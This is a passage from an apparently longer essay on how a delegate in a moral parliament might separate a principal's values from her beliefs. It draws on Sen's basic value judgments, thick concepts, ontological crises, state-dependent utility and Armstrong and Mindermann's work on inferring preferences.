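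The order of your experiences can affect the values you end up with. With factual evidence, Bayes' rule gives the same final probability whichever report you read first. But suppose you place a weight of 0.5 on wealth, a year among monks would halve that weight, and a year among traders would move it halfway to 1. If you visit the monks first, the weight falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.625, which is higher than where it started. If you visit the traders first, it rises to 0.75 and then falls to 0.375, which is lower than where it started.

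Sobel also points out that a person's informed self at thirty may disagree with the one at sixty, and neither is obviously the authority. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* suggests putting many such selves, developed along different paths, into a parliament of their own. No member would need to forget anything, but none could compare every possible life. If most of the paths led to madness, members chosen at random might produce what the essay calls "a vote by the mad". The inner parliament also needs a rule about whether its members may revise their values, since forbidding revision would still fix values, but at a later stage.

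One reply is that Sobel asks for too much. *Against utilitarianism* reconstructs his argument and finds that it depends on an adviser who never makes mistakes. Ordinary people make rough comparisons between lives all the time, and an adviser who does the same might be good enough.

This reply assumes that there is a right answer for the adviser to approximate. The philosopher David Enoch, whom a reader quotes in a comment on *Against utilitarianism*, compares the adviser to a watch. A watch needs a charged battery to be accurate, but if the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery couldn't make it wrong. Likewise, if a person's good is whatever they want, it is unclear why their informed wants should count for more than their present ones. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord have an easier answer to Enoch than Brandt does, because on their view people can be wrong about moral claims. But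 they have to show that moral inquiry tends to find the truth.

### A principal who doesn't recognise the result

Connie Rosati raised another objection in 1995, which Norlin (1995) describes in a review. She holds that a person's good has to connect with something the person cares about, and an adviser's wishes may not. For example, a woman might freely tell her friends their faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how much this hurts them, and an empathetic adviser would want her to stop. But if the woman has no empathy herself, she may have no more reason to listen than someone who hates chocolate has to order what a chocolate-loving version of them would choose. Rosati also doubts that an adviser could fully appreciate both a life of sympathy and one of determined insensitivity while keeping enough character of its own to prefer either.

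Norlin thinks this second argument reveals difficulties but doesn't prove such an adviser impossible. He adds that Rosati might accept an adviser who knew only what the person was capable of knowing. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are part of what motivates them. If the blunt woman would like to be kinder, her adviser's wishes do connect with something she cares about, but if she wouldn't, Rosati's objection stands.

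Yudkowsky recognises the same danger and measures it as *distance*, how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person who supposedly has it. At short distance, the person would readily agree with the wish; at medium distance, it would seem obvious to them only after long education and argument; and at long distance, they would find it incomprehensible. He imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has to say how an AI should work. Fred would need years of teaching, different possible Freds would probably give different answers, and the present Fred might not recognise any of them as himself.

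Yudkowsky suggests a safeguard: trust our distant future selves more when they forbid something than when they demand it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that they would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't follow. That may be a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but it is probably a good reason not to destroy the cheesecakes we have. A parliament could similarly use a principal's extrapolated values to block motions but not to propose them. Later in the essay, however, Yudkowsky decides that such limits might make a bad starting design too hard to change, and moves them to a list of features that a good future might have.

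### Ruth volunteers

Suppose Ruth spends a month volunteering in another city's drug-consumption room. She arrives disgusted that officials allow such a place, but by the end she hardly minds. Her objection has fallen from 6 points to 1, so K would now support the rooms whenever p is above 0.4, where before it had to be above about 0.73. K has to decide whether Ruth has learned a fact or changed her values.

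She may have learned ordinary facts. Perhaps she thought the staff encouraged people to take drugs and found that they spend much of the day arranging treatment. If she objected because of that belief, a written report could have had the same effect, and a delegate that updates only on facts should change its view as she did.

Or she may have learned what the place is like, which a report might not convey. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, uses the example of a fruit he has never tried. If he would love pineapple, then pineapple may be good for him even though he doesn't yet want it. A facts-only delegate can accept this as well, because someone who has always liked pleasant tastes has discovered another one. Ruth's case resembles the pineapple if what she disliked was the atmosphere she imagined. But K recorded an objection to official toleration whatever comes of it, and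 it is less clear that an atmosphere could count as evidence against that. (She might say that what she saw wasn't "toleration" at all, which raises the problem of thick concepts, those that describe and evaluate at once.)

Ruth may also have learned nothing relevant during the month. People can get used to almost anything they see every day. If she had spent the month picking up needles in a playground, her objection might have grown to 12 points, even with the same beliefs about what both places do. Her values would then depend on where she happened to volunteer. Brandt's test requires vivid exposure to all the relevant facts, so she would have to visit both places, but it doesn't specify which she should visit first.

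In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky explains why exposure alone can't settle the matter. If he became addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a wonderful idea, but he doesn't think this is a reason to give it to him now. He proposes judging future experiences by a person's current values, including their current views about acquiring new desires. By that standard, K should ask what Ruth would have said before she left. If she would have agreed to be guided by whatever she felt after the month, K can lower the objection to 1. A facts-only delegate could do the same if it had recorded that she wanted to keep her objection only if it survived a visit.

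The two rules lead to different results if Ruth foresaw the change and didn't want it. She might have refused to volunteer because she knew she would get used to the place, and thought the officials had gone wrong by getting used to it. A delegate who followed Brandt would still discount her objection if she would drop it after the visit, whereas a facts-only delegate would keep all 6 points. Yudkowsky's heroin example supports Ruth here, since she can predict that she would change her mind without accepting the change as a correction. If she never considered the question, K has no earlier answer to follow and must guess what she would have said.

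## Whether facts and values can be told apart

K could not easily tell whether Ruth's month in the drug-consumption room had taught her a fact or changed one of her values. Facts-only updating depends on this distinction, because it lets a delegate revise its probabilities, p, but not its utilities, u. The procedure assumes that everything a principal believes and cares about belongs in either p or u. If much of it belongs in neither, or in both, the delegate doesn't know what it may revise.

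### Hume's gap

In 1739 David Hume complained that writers on morals move from statements about what *is* to statements about what *ought* to be without explaining the step. Philosophers usually turn this into the rule that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises that concern only what is. The argument "Drug-consumption rooms cut deaths, so the city should open them" breaks this rule. It needs another premise, such as "the city should do whatever cuts deaths", which no study of overdoses can establish.

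If evidence alone never entails an "ought", K can accept every finding about the rooms and keep Ruth's objection without contradicting itself. But the rule covers only which statements follow from which, so K can't use it to separate Ruth's values from her factual beliefs. She says that officials should not tolerate drug use, which is an "ought" statement, but she may hold it only because she expects toleration to spread addiction. And if she calls the rooms a disgrace, she is making a value judgment without using an "ought".

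The grammar of a sentence doesn't show which side of the gap between "is" and "ought" it falls on. Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, considers the step from "doing this is good and not doing it is bad" to "you ought to do it". Hume's defenders reply that the first statement is already an "ought" in disguise. Putnam agrees, but points out that they know this from what the statement means, not from its form. He accepts that ethical judgments form a class with vague edges, as chemical judgments do, but denies that everything else belongs to a single class called "facts". Hume could draw a sharp line because he took a fact to be something the senses can register, a standard that would also rule out facts about electrons.

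In *Value Judgments and Value Neutrality in Economics*, Mongin adds that economists often rely on Hume's gap to separate facts from values, but the gap only separates facts from prescriptions, such as "the city should open the rooms". "The rooms are a good policy" is an evaluation, which attributes a quality to the rooms without yet calling for any action. Philosophers disagree about whether a prescription follows from it. People express much of what they care about through evaluations, so K would still have to sort these even with a perfect test for "ought".

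### Sen's test

The economist Amartya Sen suggested looking at how a person's judgments respond to facts. In *The Nature and Classes of Prescriptive Judgments* (1967), he calls a value judgment *basic* for a person if no conceivable change in their factual assumptions would make them revise it. His 1970 book *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* defines a basic judgment as one the person takes to apply under all conceivable circumstances. Any other value judgment is *non-basic*.

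Someone might hold, for example, that a rise in national income makes the economic situation better. Sen would ask whether they would still think so if the poor had become poorer and the rich a lot richer. If they wouldn't, the judgment is non-basic. Such judgments often form a chain. A person may oppose printing money faster than output grows because they think it causes inflation. If they give up that theory, they can still hold that governments shouldn't cause inflation, but this judgment may in turn rest on a theory about what inflation does.

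Sen was arguing against the economist Lionel Robbins, who thought science can help when people disagree about means, but that when they disagree about ends it is "thy blood or mine". Robbins's example was the morality of charging interest. Sen asked how Robbins could be sure this disagreement was about ends. A person might condemn interest because they believe moneylenders ruin the poor, in which case figures on what happens to borrowers would be relevant.

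K can put the test to Ruth by asking whether she would still object to official toleration if it didn't spread addiction, or if the neighbours had asked for the rooms. She says yes to both. K then asks whether she would still object if most visitors gave up drugs within a year because the staff had won their trust. She thinks for a while and says it wouldn't bother her then, which shows that her objection is non-basic. If she had said yes again, K would have learned only that the objection had survived three questions. Nobody can go through every conceivable circumstance, so Ruth's own assurance that nothing would change her mind wouldn't be conclusive either. As Putnam quotes him, Sen concluded that some value judgments are demonstrably non-basic, but "no value judgment is demonstrably basic".

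K also has to choose its questions carefully. Sen distinguishes *compulsive* judgments, which commit a person to a choice whatever else is true, from non-compulsive ones, which count for or against an option but can be outweighed. Suppose K asks whether Ruth would still oppose the rooms if they saved a hundred lives a year, and she says no. She may mind official toleration as much as ever but think the lives saved outweigh it, so her answer doesn't show that her objection depends on any factual belief. K should ask whether toleration would still count against the rooms at all.

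This means that nobody can give a delegate a certified list of the basic values it has been told to hold fixed. The entry "objects to official toleration, 6 points" is a hypothesis about Ruth. If K treats a non-basic value as fixed, it ignores evidence that Ruth would have wanted it to consider. If it treats a basic value as non-basic, an opponent can use a study to talk K out of something Ruth cares about for its own sake.

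K could weigh the two risks. Suppose K is 80% sure that the objection is basic, and thinks that if it isn't, it rests on a prediction that the evidence has refuted. The expected objection is then 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 points, and K's score for the rooms changes from 15p − 11 to 15p − 9.8, where p is the probability that they cut deaths. At p = 0.7 the score rises from −0.5 to +0.7, so K votes for the rooms even though it still thinks Ruth would probably want it to vote against them. K would do better to ask her another question before voting.

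The test doesn't show that all values are beliefs about facts. Ruth could restate her view as "officials should not tolerate drug use unless tolerating it leads people to give it up", which might be basic. A complete utility function would be basic by construction, because it would already cover every circumstance. Ruth has never considered most circumstances, so K's record of her values is a summary with many of the conditions missing.

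A more awkward problem is that K must already know which assumptions are factual, because Sen's test applies to changes in *factual* assumptions. Suppose Ruth says she would drop her objection if the rooms treated drug users rather than just tolerating them. A nurse watches someone inject and has oxygen ready. K can find out everything the nurse does and still not know whether to call it treatment or toleration.

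### Words that describe and evaluate at once

When Ruth says "toleration", she both describes and criticises what officials are doing. "Toleration" is therefore a thick concept, in Bernard Williams's term, unlike thin concepts such as "good" and "ought", which evaluate but describe little or nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives the example of "selfish". To call an act selfish is to criticise it and to say that the agent put herself ahead of other people to some degree.

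A facts-only delegate would like to split each thick concept, putting the description into p and the criticism into u. Putnam, drawing on Iris Murdoch and John McDowell, argues that this is impossible. His main example is "cruel", and his argument has six steps.

1. People use "cruel" to state facts. A historian can write that a regime's cruelties provoked rebellions, and be right or wrong about it.
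2. They also use it to criticise. Nobody would understand "he is a very cruel person and a good man" without some further explanation.
3. If the word were a neutral description plus a separate attitude, someone could give the description without using "cruel" or a synonym, and it would pick out the same acts.
4. Nobody has managed to do this.
5. To recognise new cases of cruelty, a speaker has to take up the point of view of people who condemn it, at least in imagination.
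6. The description therefore can't be separated from the evaluation. Someone who ignored the evaluation would no longer know which acts the word applies to.

In support of the fourth step, Putnam tests "causing deep suffering", the obvious candidate for a neutral description of cruelty. Surgeons caused terrible pain before there were anaesthetics, but they weren't normally being cruel. Someone who corrupts a gifted young person to stop them fulfilling their talent may be extremely cruel, even if the victim never feels any obvious pain. "Suffering" isn't a neutral word either, since it doesn't just mean pain. Putnam grants that a person can know an act is cruel and do it anyway, which is consistent with the fifth step.

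One of the philosopher R. M. Hare's two defenses of the split was that some of these words are plain descriptions. He discusses a boy who hits a classmate for spitting in his face. The teacher calls the blow rude, and the boy later grins at his opponent and admits that it was. Hare took this to show that someone can accept the description without condemning the act. Putnam replies that the boy may think that rudeness always counts against an act, but that his opponent deserved it. If rudeness does count against an act, that would explain why people find it worth saying that it is sometimes right to be rude, but not that it is sometimes right to go to a restaurant.

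Hare's other defence was that the speaker adds the evaluation. He argued that we can say a man was made to suffer deeply and then add that there was nothing wrong in it. Simon Blackburn also treats the attitude as separable from the description and supplied by the speaker. This is clearly right for some words. People can say "politician" with a sneer without changing who counts as a politician.

A defender of the split still needs to give a neutral description of "cruel", but the lack of one proves less than Putnam suggests. People recognise faces they couldn't define in words, and nobody concludes that a face is more than its physical features. The acts we call cruel might likewise share a neutral pattern that is too complicated to state. McDowell is more cautious than Putnam in the passage Putnam quotes, where he only doubts that the separation can *always* succeed.

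A facts-only delegate doesn't need to settle this, because its utility function assigns values to states of the world and doesn't require a neutral definition of "cruel". If two prisons are alike in every detail, including what the guards do and how the prisoners feel, it makes no sense to call only one of them cruel. Mongin, who thinks that thick concepts can't be split, also holds that an evaluative term depends on descriptive ones as a mathematical function depends on its inputs, though no list of descriptions means the same as the evaluative term. K can therefore keep its beliefs about how a prison is run in p, and Ruth's response to prisons run that way in u.

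But to work out that response, K has to understand Ruth's outlook well enough to apply it to prisons she has never thought about. K can't look the response up in a dictionary. It also can't ask a panel of experts whether the prison is cruel and enter their answer as a fact, because the experts may have a different outlook from Ruth's.

K also has to describe the prison in some vocabulary, and a vocabulary free of all human interests would be useless. Williams thought that only an ideal physics could describe the world as it is in itself. Putnam quotes the economist Vivian Walsh's reply that economists sometimes have to explain why shoppers rejected a shade of green, and an ideal physics might not include the concept "green". A council inspecting a prison needs to know whether guards threaten or humiliate people, and these words are already somewhat thick. In practice, therefore, a description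 is neutral enough for a parliament if delegates who will vote differently apply it to the same cases. If L and K agree about when a guard has threatened a prisoner, they can treat threats as facts and argue about cruelty afterwards.

Putnam also finds values in science. Scientists prefer simple, coherent theories, and he counts these preferences as values because they guide what people ought to believe. This is less of a threat to facts-only updating, because L and K can both prefer simple theories of addiction while wanting very different things for the city. However, a delegate's other values may also affect what it believes.

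### Poverty and tons of cement

Mongin looks for a position between the view that facts and values can always be separated and the view that they never can. He imagines asking a group of economists which of three claims are value judgments. Nearly all would say that the claim "a more equal distribution of income is more just" is a value judgment. Most would say that the claim "income is less unequally distributed than wealth in most countries, according to the Gini coefficient", a standard measure of inequality, is not. He expects them to disagree about the claim "people with less than $5 a day live in poverty".

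His own test has two stages. He first examines a statement's predicates, the words that attribute a quality or relation to something. "Just" is evaluative, while "more equal by the Gini coefficient" is not. He then asks whether the speaker sincerely asserts the statement. An actor who recites Hamlet's lines makes no judgment, and neither does a central banker who praises a policy only to steer the markets. If an economist writes that Margaret Thatcher believed active trade unions were bad for the economy, "bad" is evaluative, but the value judgment is Thatcher's. The second stage is useful in a parliament because it lets L accept "Ruth thinks the rooms are a disgrace" as a fact about Ruth while thinking the rooms are a credit to the city.

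Mongin admits he can't define an evaluative predicate and instead lists some typical marks. Evaluative predicates come in degrees, imply a comparison with an ideal or standard, depend on someone's point of view and have some connection with action. Evidence also bears on them less directly than on descriptions. None of these marks is very informative alone, but Mongin thinks most of us are fairly good at recognising evaluative words in practice.

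The poverty claim is difficult because "poverty" is a thick term, meaning that it describes and evaluates at the same time. Suppose one economist says that people who have enough food, basic schooling and health care don't live in poverty, and another says that they do if they can afford nothing more. The two economists may agree about what these people eat and earn. According to Mongin, they disagree about poverty because they disagree about how bad it is to have only the bare necessities, and they won't settle the matter until they discuss that directly. Treating the word as ambiguous wouldn't solve the problem, because "poverty" describes and evaluates in a single use, whereas an ambiguous word such as "bank" has only one of its meanings on a given occasion.

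Many terms in economics describe facts without making a value judgment. Mongin gives tons of cement, numbers of supermarkets and rates of income tax as examples, in reply to the economist Gunnar Myrdal, who held that the main concepts of social science are loaded with values throughout. An economist can also measure inequality in France without judging it good or bad.

A parliament might try to avoid the difficulty by defining "poverty" as living on less than $5 a day. The delegates could then count the poor and agree on the total. But suppose a million people live on $4.90 a day, and a new scheme gives each of them another 20 cents. A million people have escaped poverty under this definition, but a principal who wants to end poverty and shares the second economist's view of it would see almost no improvement. The delegate should accept the count as a fact and still judge the scheme by what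 its principal means by poverty.

Even a record of a principal's values can contain someone else's values. Max Weber thought that a social scientist could describe the values of a typical trade unionist without endorsing them. Mongin objects that the trade unionist's judgments may contradict one another or leave gaps. Logic can show that the judgments are inconsistent, but it doesn't determine which one to drop, and scientists may be inclined to keep the ones they share. Similarly, a clerk who tidies up Ruth's views on drug-consumption rooms and on bars before K takes its seat could strengthen or weaken her objection. A clerk who favours the rooms might not notice that tidying up her views involved a choice.

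### When the thing valued doesn't exist

New facts can also take away what a value was about. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) studies this problem in machines but notes that people face it too. An *ontology* here is an agent's model of what exists. He imagines a machine that knows only classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of how atoms move. When the machine adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it can no longer use its goal to rank the states in its new ontology.

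If a delegate learns that the world contains different things than it had supposed, it will assign probability to states for which nobody specified a utility. It can't follow the instruction to leave the utility function u unchanged, because u is undefined for states the delegate needs to evaluate.

De Blanc proposes translating the old goal into the new model. In his example, a machine models a corridor as having four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that there are five. De Blanc matches new positions with old ones so that the two models agree as closely as possible on where the machine will be after moving left or right, and on whether it will see the left end, the right end or neither. His program matched each end with the corresponding end, and divided the new middle position about equally between the two old middle ones. The right-hand end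 kept its value of 1 and every other position was worth 0, as most people would expect.

He calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) instead has designers describe the objects that matter and has the machine search its learned model for whatever fits the description.

Suppose a principal, Martin, opposes research on human embryos because he thinks each has a soul from conception, and then comes to believe that there are no souls. De Blanc's method matches things by the observations they lead to. It works in the corridor example because the right-hand end still looks like the right-hand end. If a soul was never supposed to make an observable difference, the method has nothing to match.

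Martin may have thought of the soul as the part of a person that thinks and feels. If so, on learning that there are no souls, he would naturally care about consciousness instead. An embryo without a nervous system presumably lacks consciousness, so he would no longer object to research on such embryos. Or the soul may have been his explanation of why every human life is sacred, in which case he could give up the explanation and keep the objection. The discovery that there are no souls therefore doesn't determine how his delegate should vote.

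Personal identity raises the same difficulty. Many people want to go on living, and wouldn't accept a perfect replica as a substitute. Suppose a machine destroyed someone's body and built two exact copies, each with all that person's memories. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that once we know everything about the bodies and the memories, there is no further fact about which copy, if either, is the original person. If he is right, no fact settles whether that person's wish to survive has been fulfilled. A milder version of the problem occurs in nature when an early embryo splits into identical twins. Someone who values each individual from conception has to say which individual was there before the split.

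A delegate in this position can't stay neutral by doing nothing. Deleting the value would treat Martin as though he had cared only about souls, and moving it to something else would revise u, which the rule forbids. The least intrusive option is to ask him. If that is impossible, the delegate can look for the translation that best fits his other judgments. For example, if Martin has always wanted doctors to protect patients in irreversible comas, he probably values human life and not just consciousness.

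### Sorting single sentences

Councils rarely label their disagreements as being about facts or values, and a single sentence they debate, such as "this policy is safe", may raise several kinds of question. Suppose L and K agree that the drug-consumption rooms will have one death in every million visits, but L calls them safe and K doesn't. They may be using the word differently, if L is comparing the rooms with injecting alone in an alley and K with not injecting at all. Or they may mean the same thing by it but disagree about how much risk is acceptable. They can usually drop "safe" and work with the figure, because it contains everything that evidence can establish about the rooms' safety record.

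"Fish suffer" is harder to reduce to a figure. Whether a hooked fish feels anything is a very hard factual question, and experiments on how fish respond to painkillers may bear on it. People also need to decide whether brief pain counts as suffering if the animal never dwells on it. How much the suffering matters is a question of value. As with Kira's delegates and the clams, a delegate should find out which of these questions its principal is answering before reading the experiments.

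People who disagree about whether "the embryo is a person" may agree on all the biology. Some use "person" to mean a living human organism, while others mean a being that can think, or one with a right to protection. In the last sense, the sentence already contains a conclusion about how to treat embryos. A delegate that accepted the sentence in that sense as an expert finding would have changed its values without noticing.

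The table divides these sentences and some others into their parts. The "mixed" column gives whatever resists division.

| Statement | Factual part | Definitional part | Evaluative part | Mixed part | What a facts-only delegate should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The embryo is a person" | When a nervous system develops; when twins can form | Whether a person is a human organism, a thinking being or a legal category | Whether the embryo has a claim to protection | "Person" can name a kind of being and grant it protection at once | Update on the biology, keep the principal's grounds for protection, and refuse any definition that decides the vote |
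| "This policy is safe" | How likely each harm is | Safe for whom, and compared with what | How much risk is acceptable | Very little, once the figures are available | Replace the word with the figures and apply the principal's own attitude to risk |
| "Fish suffer" | Whether fish feel pain | Whether brief pain counts as suffering | How much the suffering matters | "Suffering" already presents the feeling as bad | Update on the experiments and keep the weight that the principal gives to any creature's suffering |
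| "This prison is cruel" | What guards do and how prisoners react | Whether the word covers neglect as well as intended harm | How strongly cruelty counts against the prison | Which treatment is cruel, since no neutral description picks it out | Agree the details with the other delegates, then judge them from the principal's outlook |
| "These families live in poverty" | What they earn, eat and can afford | Where an official poverty line falls | How bad it is to have only the necessities | Where the line ought to fall | Accept the official count as a statistic, but judge policies by the principal's idea of poverty |
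| "The city is tolerating drug use" | What staff and police do | Whether supervision counts as toleration | Whether toleration is wrong in itself | Whether a nurse who supervises an injection condones it | Describe the rooms to the principal in detail and ask whether the objection applies to them |
| "Embryos have souls" | Whether there are souls, if evidence can bear on this at all | What a soul is supposed to be | What a soul's presence would forbid | What the principal values if there are no souls | Update the belief, but ask the principal before deleting the value or moving it to something else |

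## Recovering a principal's values separately from their beliefs

Even a delegate that could sort every sentence perfectly would need to know what its principal believes and how much she cares about each result. Delegate K uses numbers for both. Ruth gives drug-consumption rooms a 30% chance of cutting deaths, and she values them at +4 if they do and −11 if they draw in new users instead. K has to get these numbers from Ruth, and the obvious way is to watch what she chooses.

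### Two principals who always choose alike

K's score of −6.5 for the rooms is the sum of two products, 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 and 0.7 × −11 = −7.7. Suppose another resident, Nora, gives the rooms a 60% chance of cutting deaths and values them at +2 if they do and −19.25 if they don't. Her products are 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and 0.4 × −19.25 = −7.7, the same as Ruth's. Suppose also that everything else is worth half as much to Nora as to Ruth if the rooms cut deaths, and 1.75 times as much if they don't. The two women will then make the same choice in every vote, bet and purchase.

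Anyone can construct such a double. Take a person with probabilities p(s) and utilities u(a, s), and pick any other probabilities q(s) that give every state some chance. Then

p(s) × u(a, s) = q(s) × [p(s)/q(s) × u(a, s)]

so a person with probabilities q and the utilities in brackets would choose identically. Halving a state's probability changes nothing if everything that could happen in that state becomes twice as valuable.

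Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed but may recover within a year. An insurer offers to pay her $100,000 if he doesn't, and she is willing to pay at most $10,000 for the policy. If a dollar were worth the same to her either way, she would have to think he had a 90% chance of recovery. In fact she gives him 10%. She won't pay more because, on these figures, a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he is well enough to enjoy it with her.

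Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, makes the same point with two currencies, following Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane. Suppose a euro will be worth one dollar if the left wins an election and two dollars if the right wins. A voter is indifferent between getting a dollar if the left wins and getting a dollar if the right wins, which means she is also indifferent between a euro if the left wins and half a euro if the right wins. Her choices are consistent with thinking the parties equally likely to win, if a dollar is worth the same to her whoever wins, but also with thinking the right twice as likely to win as the left, if a euro is worth the same to her whoever wins.

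### Savage's assumption

Savage's theory of choice avoids the problem by assuming that utility is *state-independent*, meaning that an outcome is worth the same to a person whatever state the world is in. Nora's utilities then cannot be a rescaled version of Ruth's, and only one set of probabilities fits a person's choices.

The assumption is reasonable for a small bet on a race between strangers' horses. It is much less reasonable when people care about the state itself, as they often do in the areas Tsakas lists, including insurance, medical decisions, legal judgments and house purchases. Savage told the economist Robert Aumann that the problem was serious, but that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

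People's choices can't show whether the assumption is true, because the rescaled utilities fit the same choices. Robert Nau, in *The shape of incomplete preferences*, calls the assumption "ultimately arbitrary and untestable". Frank Ramsey suggested starting from an event that the person doesn't care about for its own sake, but Baccelli points out that choices can't establish that the person is indifferent to the event either.

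### When a parliament needs the separation

Some decision theorists see no need to separate beliefs from values, since Ruth's numbers and Nora's predict the same behaviour. Tsakas replies that other people may want to use the belief itself. For example, the paralysed man's employer might renew his contract only if he is likely to recover, and would be badly misled by a figure of 90%. Whether a moral parliament needs the belief itself depends on which rule it follows.

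| | Ruth | Nora |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the rooms cut deaths | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Value if they cut deaths | +4 | +2 |
| Value if they draw in new users | −11 | −19.25 |
| Score now | −6.5 | −6.5 |
| Score after a successful pilot, right nine times in ten | +0.9 | +0.5 |
| Score at a common probability of 0.9 | +2.5 | −0.1 |

In the shared-evidence version of facts-only updating, K can mistake Ruth for Nora without doing harm. After a successful pilot, both women favour the rooms. Their scores in the new situation all differ by the same proportion, so the two women would still accept the same trades. This holds for any evidence, as long as K knows how reliable the principal thinks that evidence is.

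In the common-probability version, the mistake changes K's vote. K discards the principal's probability and keeps her utilities, so it has to separate the two in their product. At a probability of 0.9, Ruth wants the rooms and Nora narrowly doesn't.

Forbidding spurious agreements requires separating values from beliefs, though bargaining on existing beliefs does not, because Critch and Russell's robot uses only the products of probability and utility. Alice seemed to be 90% sure that the cake would be red, but she might instead think red and green equally likely and enjoy a red cake nine times as much. If Bob also thinks the colors equally likely but enjoys a green cake nine times as much, their deal isn't a bet on a disputed fact, and it passes the no-betting test at a shared probability of one half. Brandl's rule for averaging probabilities has the same difficulty, because each person's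 probabilities can be inferred from their preferences only under the assumption that an outcome's utility doesn't depend on the state.

### Goals and mistakes

So far, Ruth and Nora have chosen sensibly given their own beliefs and values. Real people also forget things, misjudge risks and give in to temptation, so an observer has to work out which of their choices are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone isn't enough to do this. They describe a person as a goal plus a *planner*, which turns the goal into actions and contains all the person's biases and errors. For any goal and any behaviour, some planner would turn that goal into that behaviour. If Ruth votes against the rooms, she may dislike them, or she may want them and have a planner that reliably makes her vote against what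 she wants.

Scientists usually handle this sort of problem by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and find that the simplest ones include some useless ones:

- The person wants nothing and just behaves this way.
- The person wants, at every moment, to do exactly what they are doing, and never makes a mistake.
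- The person wants the opposite of everything they do, and always fails.

Each of these needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself. Simplicity doesn't even determine whether a person wants something or its opposite. If you reverse both the goal and the planner in a sensible account of Ruth, the program is barely longer and predicts the same votes.

A sensible account probably takes a much longer program, because it has to specify human biases in detail. In one experiment, for example, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods. An account of those people's goals would have to state how large the effect was and why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the program would be longer but don't prove it, and their results also depend on a "reasonable" programming language,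 which nobody has defined exactly.

More data wouldn't help, because the argument already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Talking to the person doesn't avoid the problem either, since speech is also behaviour. K can learn from Ruth's answers only if it assumes that she usually knows what she wants and tells the truth about it. That assumption seems safe, but it has to come from somewhere other than her behaviour.

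### Asking about beliefs

The simplest remedy is to ask Ruth how likely she thinks the rooms are to cut deaths, but she may slant her answer if she knows it will affect K's vote. Experimenters often address this problem by paying for accuracy under a rule such as the Brier score, which normally rewards honesty. The rule fails when people have a stake in the outcome. The wife in Tsakas's example would do best to report a 90% chance of recovery, because that earns her the most money in the case where she values money most.

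A person's sincere answer can still partly reflect their values. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) models motivated reasoning as a preference-driven distortion in how people interpret information. If Ruth discounts good news about the rooms because she dislikes them, her 30% is already lower than it would otherwise be. K would then count her dislike twice, once in the probability and once in the utility.

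Tsakas has a way around the problem of stakes. The wife learns that her husband has an even chance of receiving a new drug in a trial, and will otherwise get a placebo without knowing it. Suppose she thinks the drug would raise his chance of recovery from 10% to 30%. The experimenter asks her to price a ticket worth a dollar if he had the placebo, rather than to bet on his recovery. She says she would pay 25 cents for the ticket if he recovers and about 56 cents if he doesn't.

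Money is worth more to her if he recovers, but within each case it is worth the same whichever treatment he had, so her stake in his health doesn't distort either price. Let r be her overall chance that he recovers. Since the placebo has a known chance of one half,

0.25 × r + 0.5625 × (1 − r) = 0.5

which gives r = 0.2. Her chance of his recovering on the placebo is then 0.2 × 0.25 / 0.5 = 10%, which is what she believed before anyone mentioned a trial.

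The method would also work with a prediction that may have come from either an expert or a charlatan, in place of an actual drug, and a city could use one to question Ruth about the rooms. But she would have to be fairly good at conditional probabilities, because Tsakas assumes that people update by Bayes' rule and would need extra data to correct for those who don't.

### Stipulating the facts

K could also specify the probability in its question, for example by asking Ruth and Nora whether they would open the rooms if they knew the rooms had an 80% chance of cutting deaths. Ruth would say yes because her threshold is about 73%, and Nora would say no because hers is about 91%. Their answers would let K tell them apart, which no ordinary choice could do.

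*On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) formalized this idea. It requires a person's actual preferences to be consistent with those they would have under a hypothetical probability distribution, and derives probabilities and utilities from both sets of preferences. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (Karni and Mongin, 2000) showed that the answer can depend on which hypothetical distribution the questioner picks. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (Karni and Schmeidler, 2016) combines real choices with preferences among lotteries whose prizes are pairs, such as "he recovers and you have $10,000". Because the lotteries have stated odds, the person's preferences among them reveal how much they value each pair, and their real choices then reveal what they believe.

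People have little reason to think hard about hypothetical questions, because their answers have no consequences. They also often reject the stipulated facts. If Ruth is told to assume 80% but privately thinks the figure is closer to 50%, she will say no, and K will record a stronger objection than she has.

Real choices can reveal more when people can influence the outcome. The amount the wife would pay for a treatment is some evidence of how much she cares whether her husband recovers, and of how she values money once he has. Some economists have held that choices can reveal beliefs only in such cases. Baccelli disputes this for people whose choices don't follow expected utility. Either way, Ruth has little influence over whether the rooms work.

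### Assuming things about people

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about what others want and where they go wrong. For example, we assume that a man who runs for a bus and misses it wanted to catch it. Their theorem applies to human observers too, so we must be relying on shared assumptions that we didn't get from behaviour alone. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few of them, combined with enough data, would be enough to infer the rest.

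Choosing these assumptions is difficult. A common one is that people choose better options more often than worse ones and make random errors. If people make the same error every time, a program that relies on this assumption will treat the error as a preference. People's intuitions also vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which the order of the questions changed what people said about their own values.

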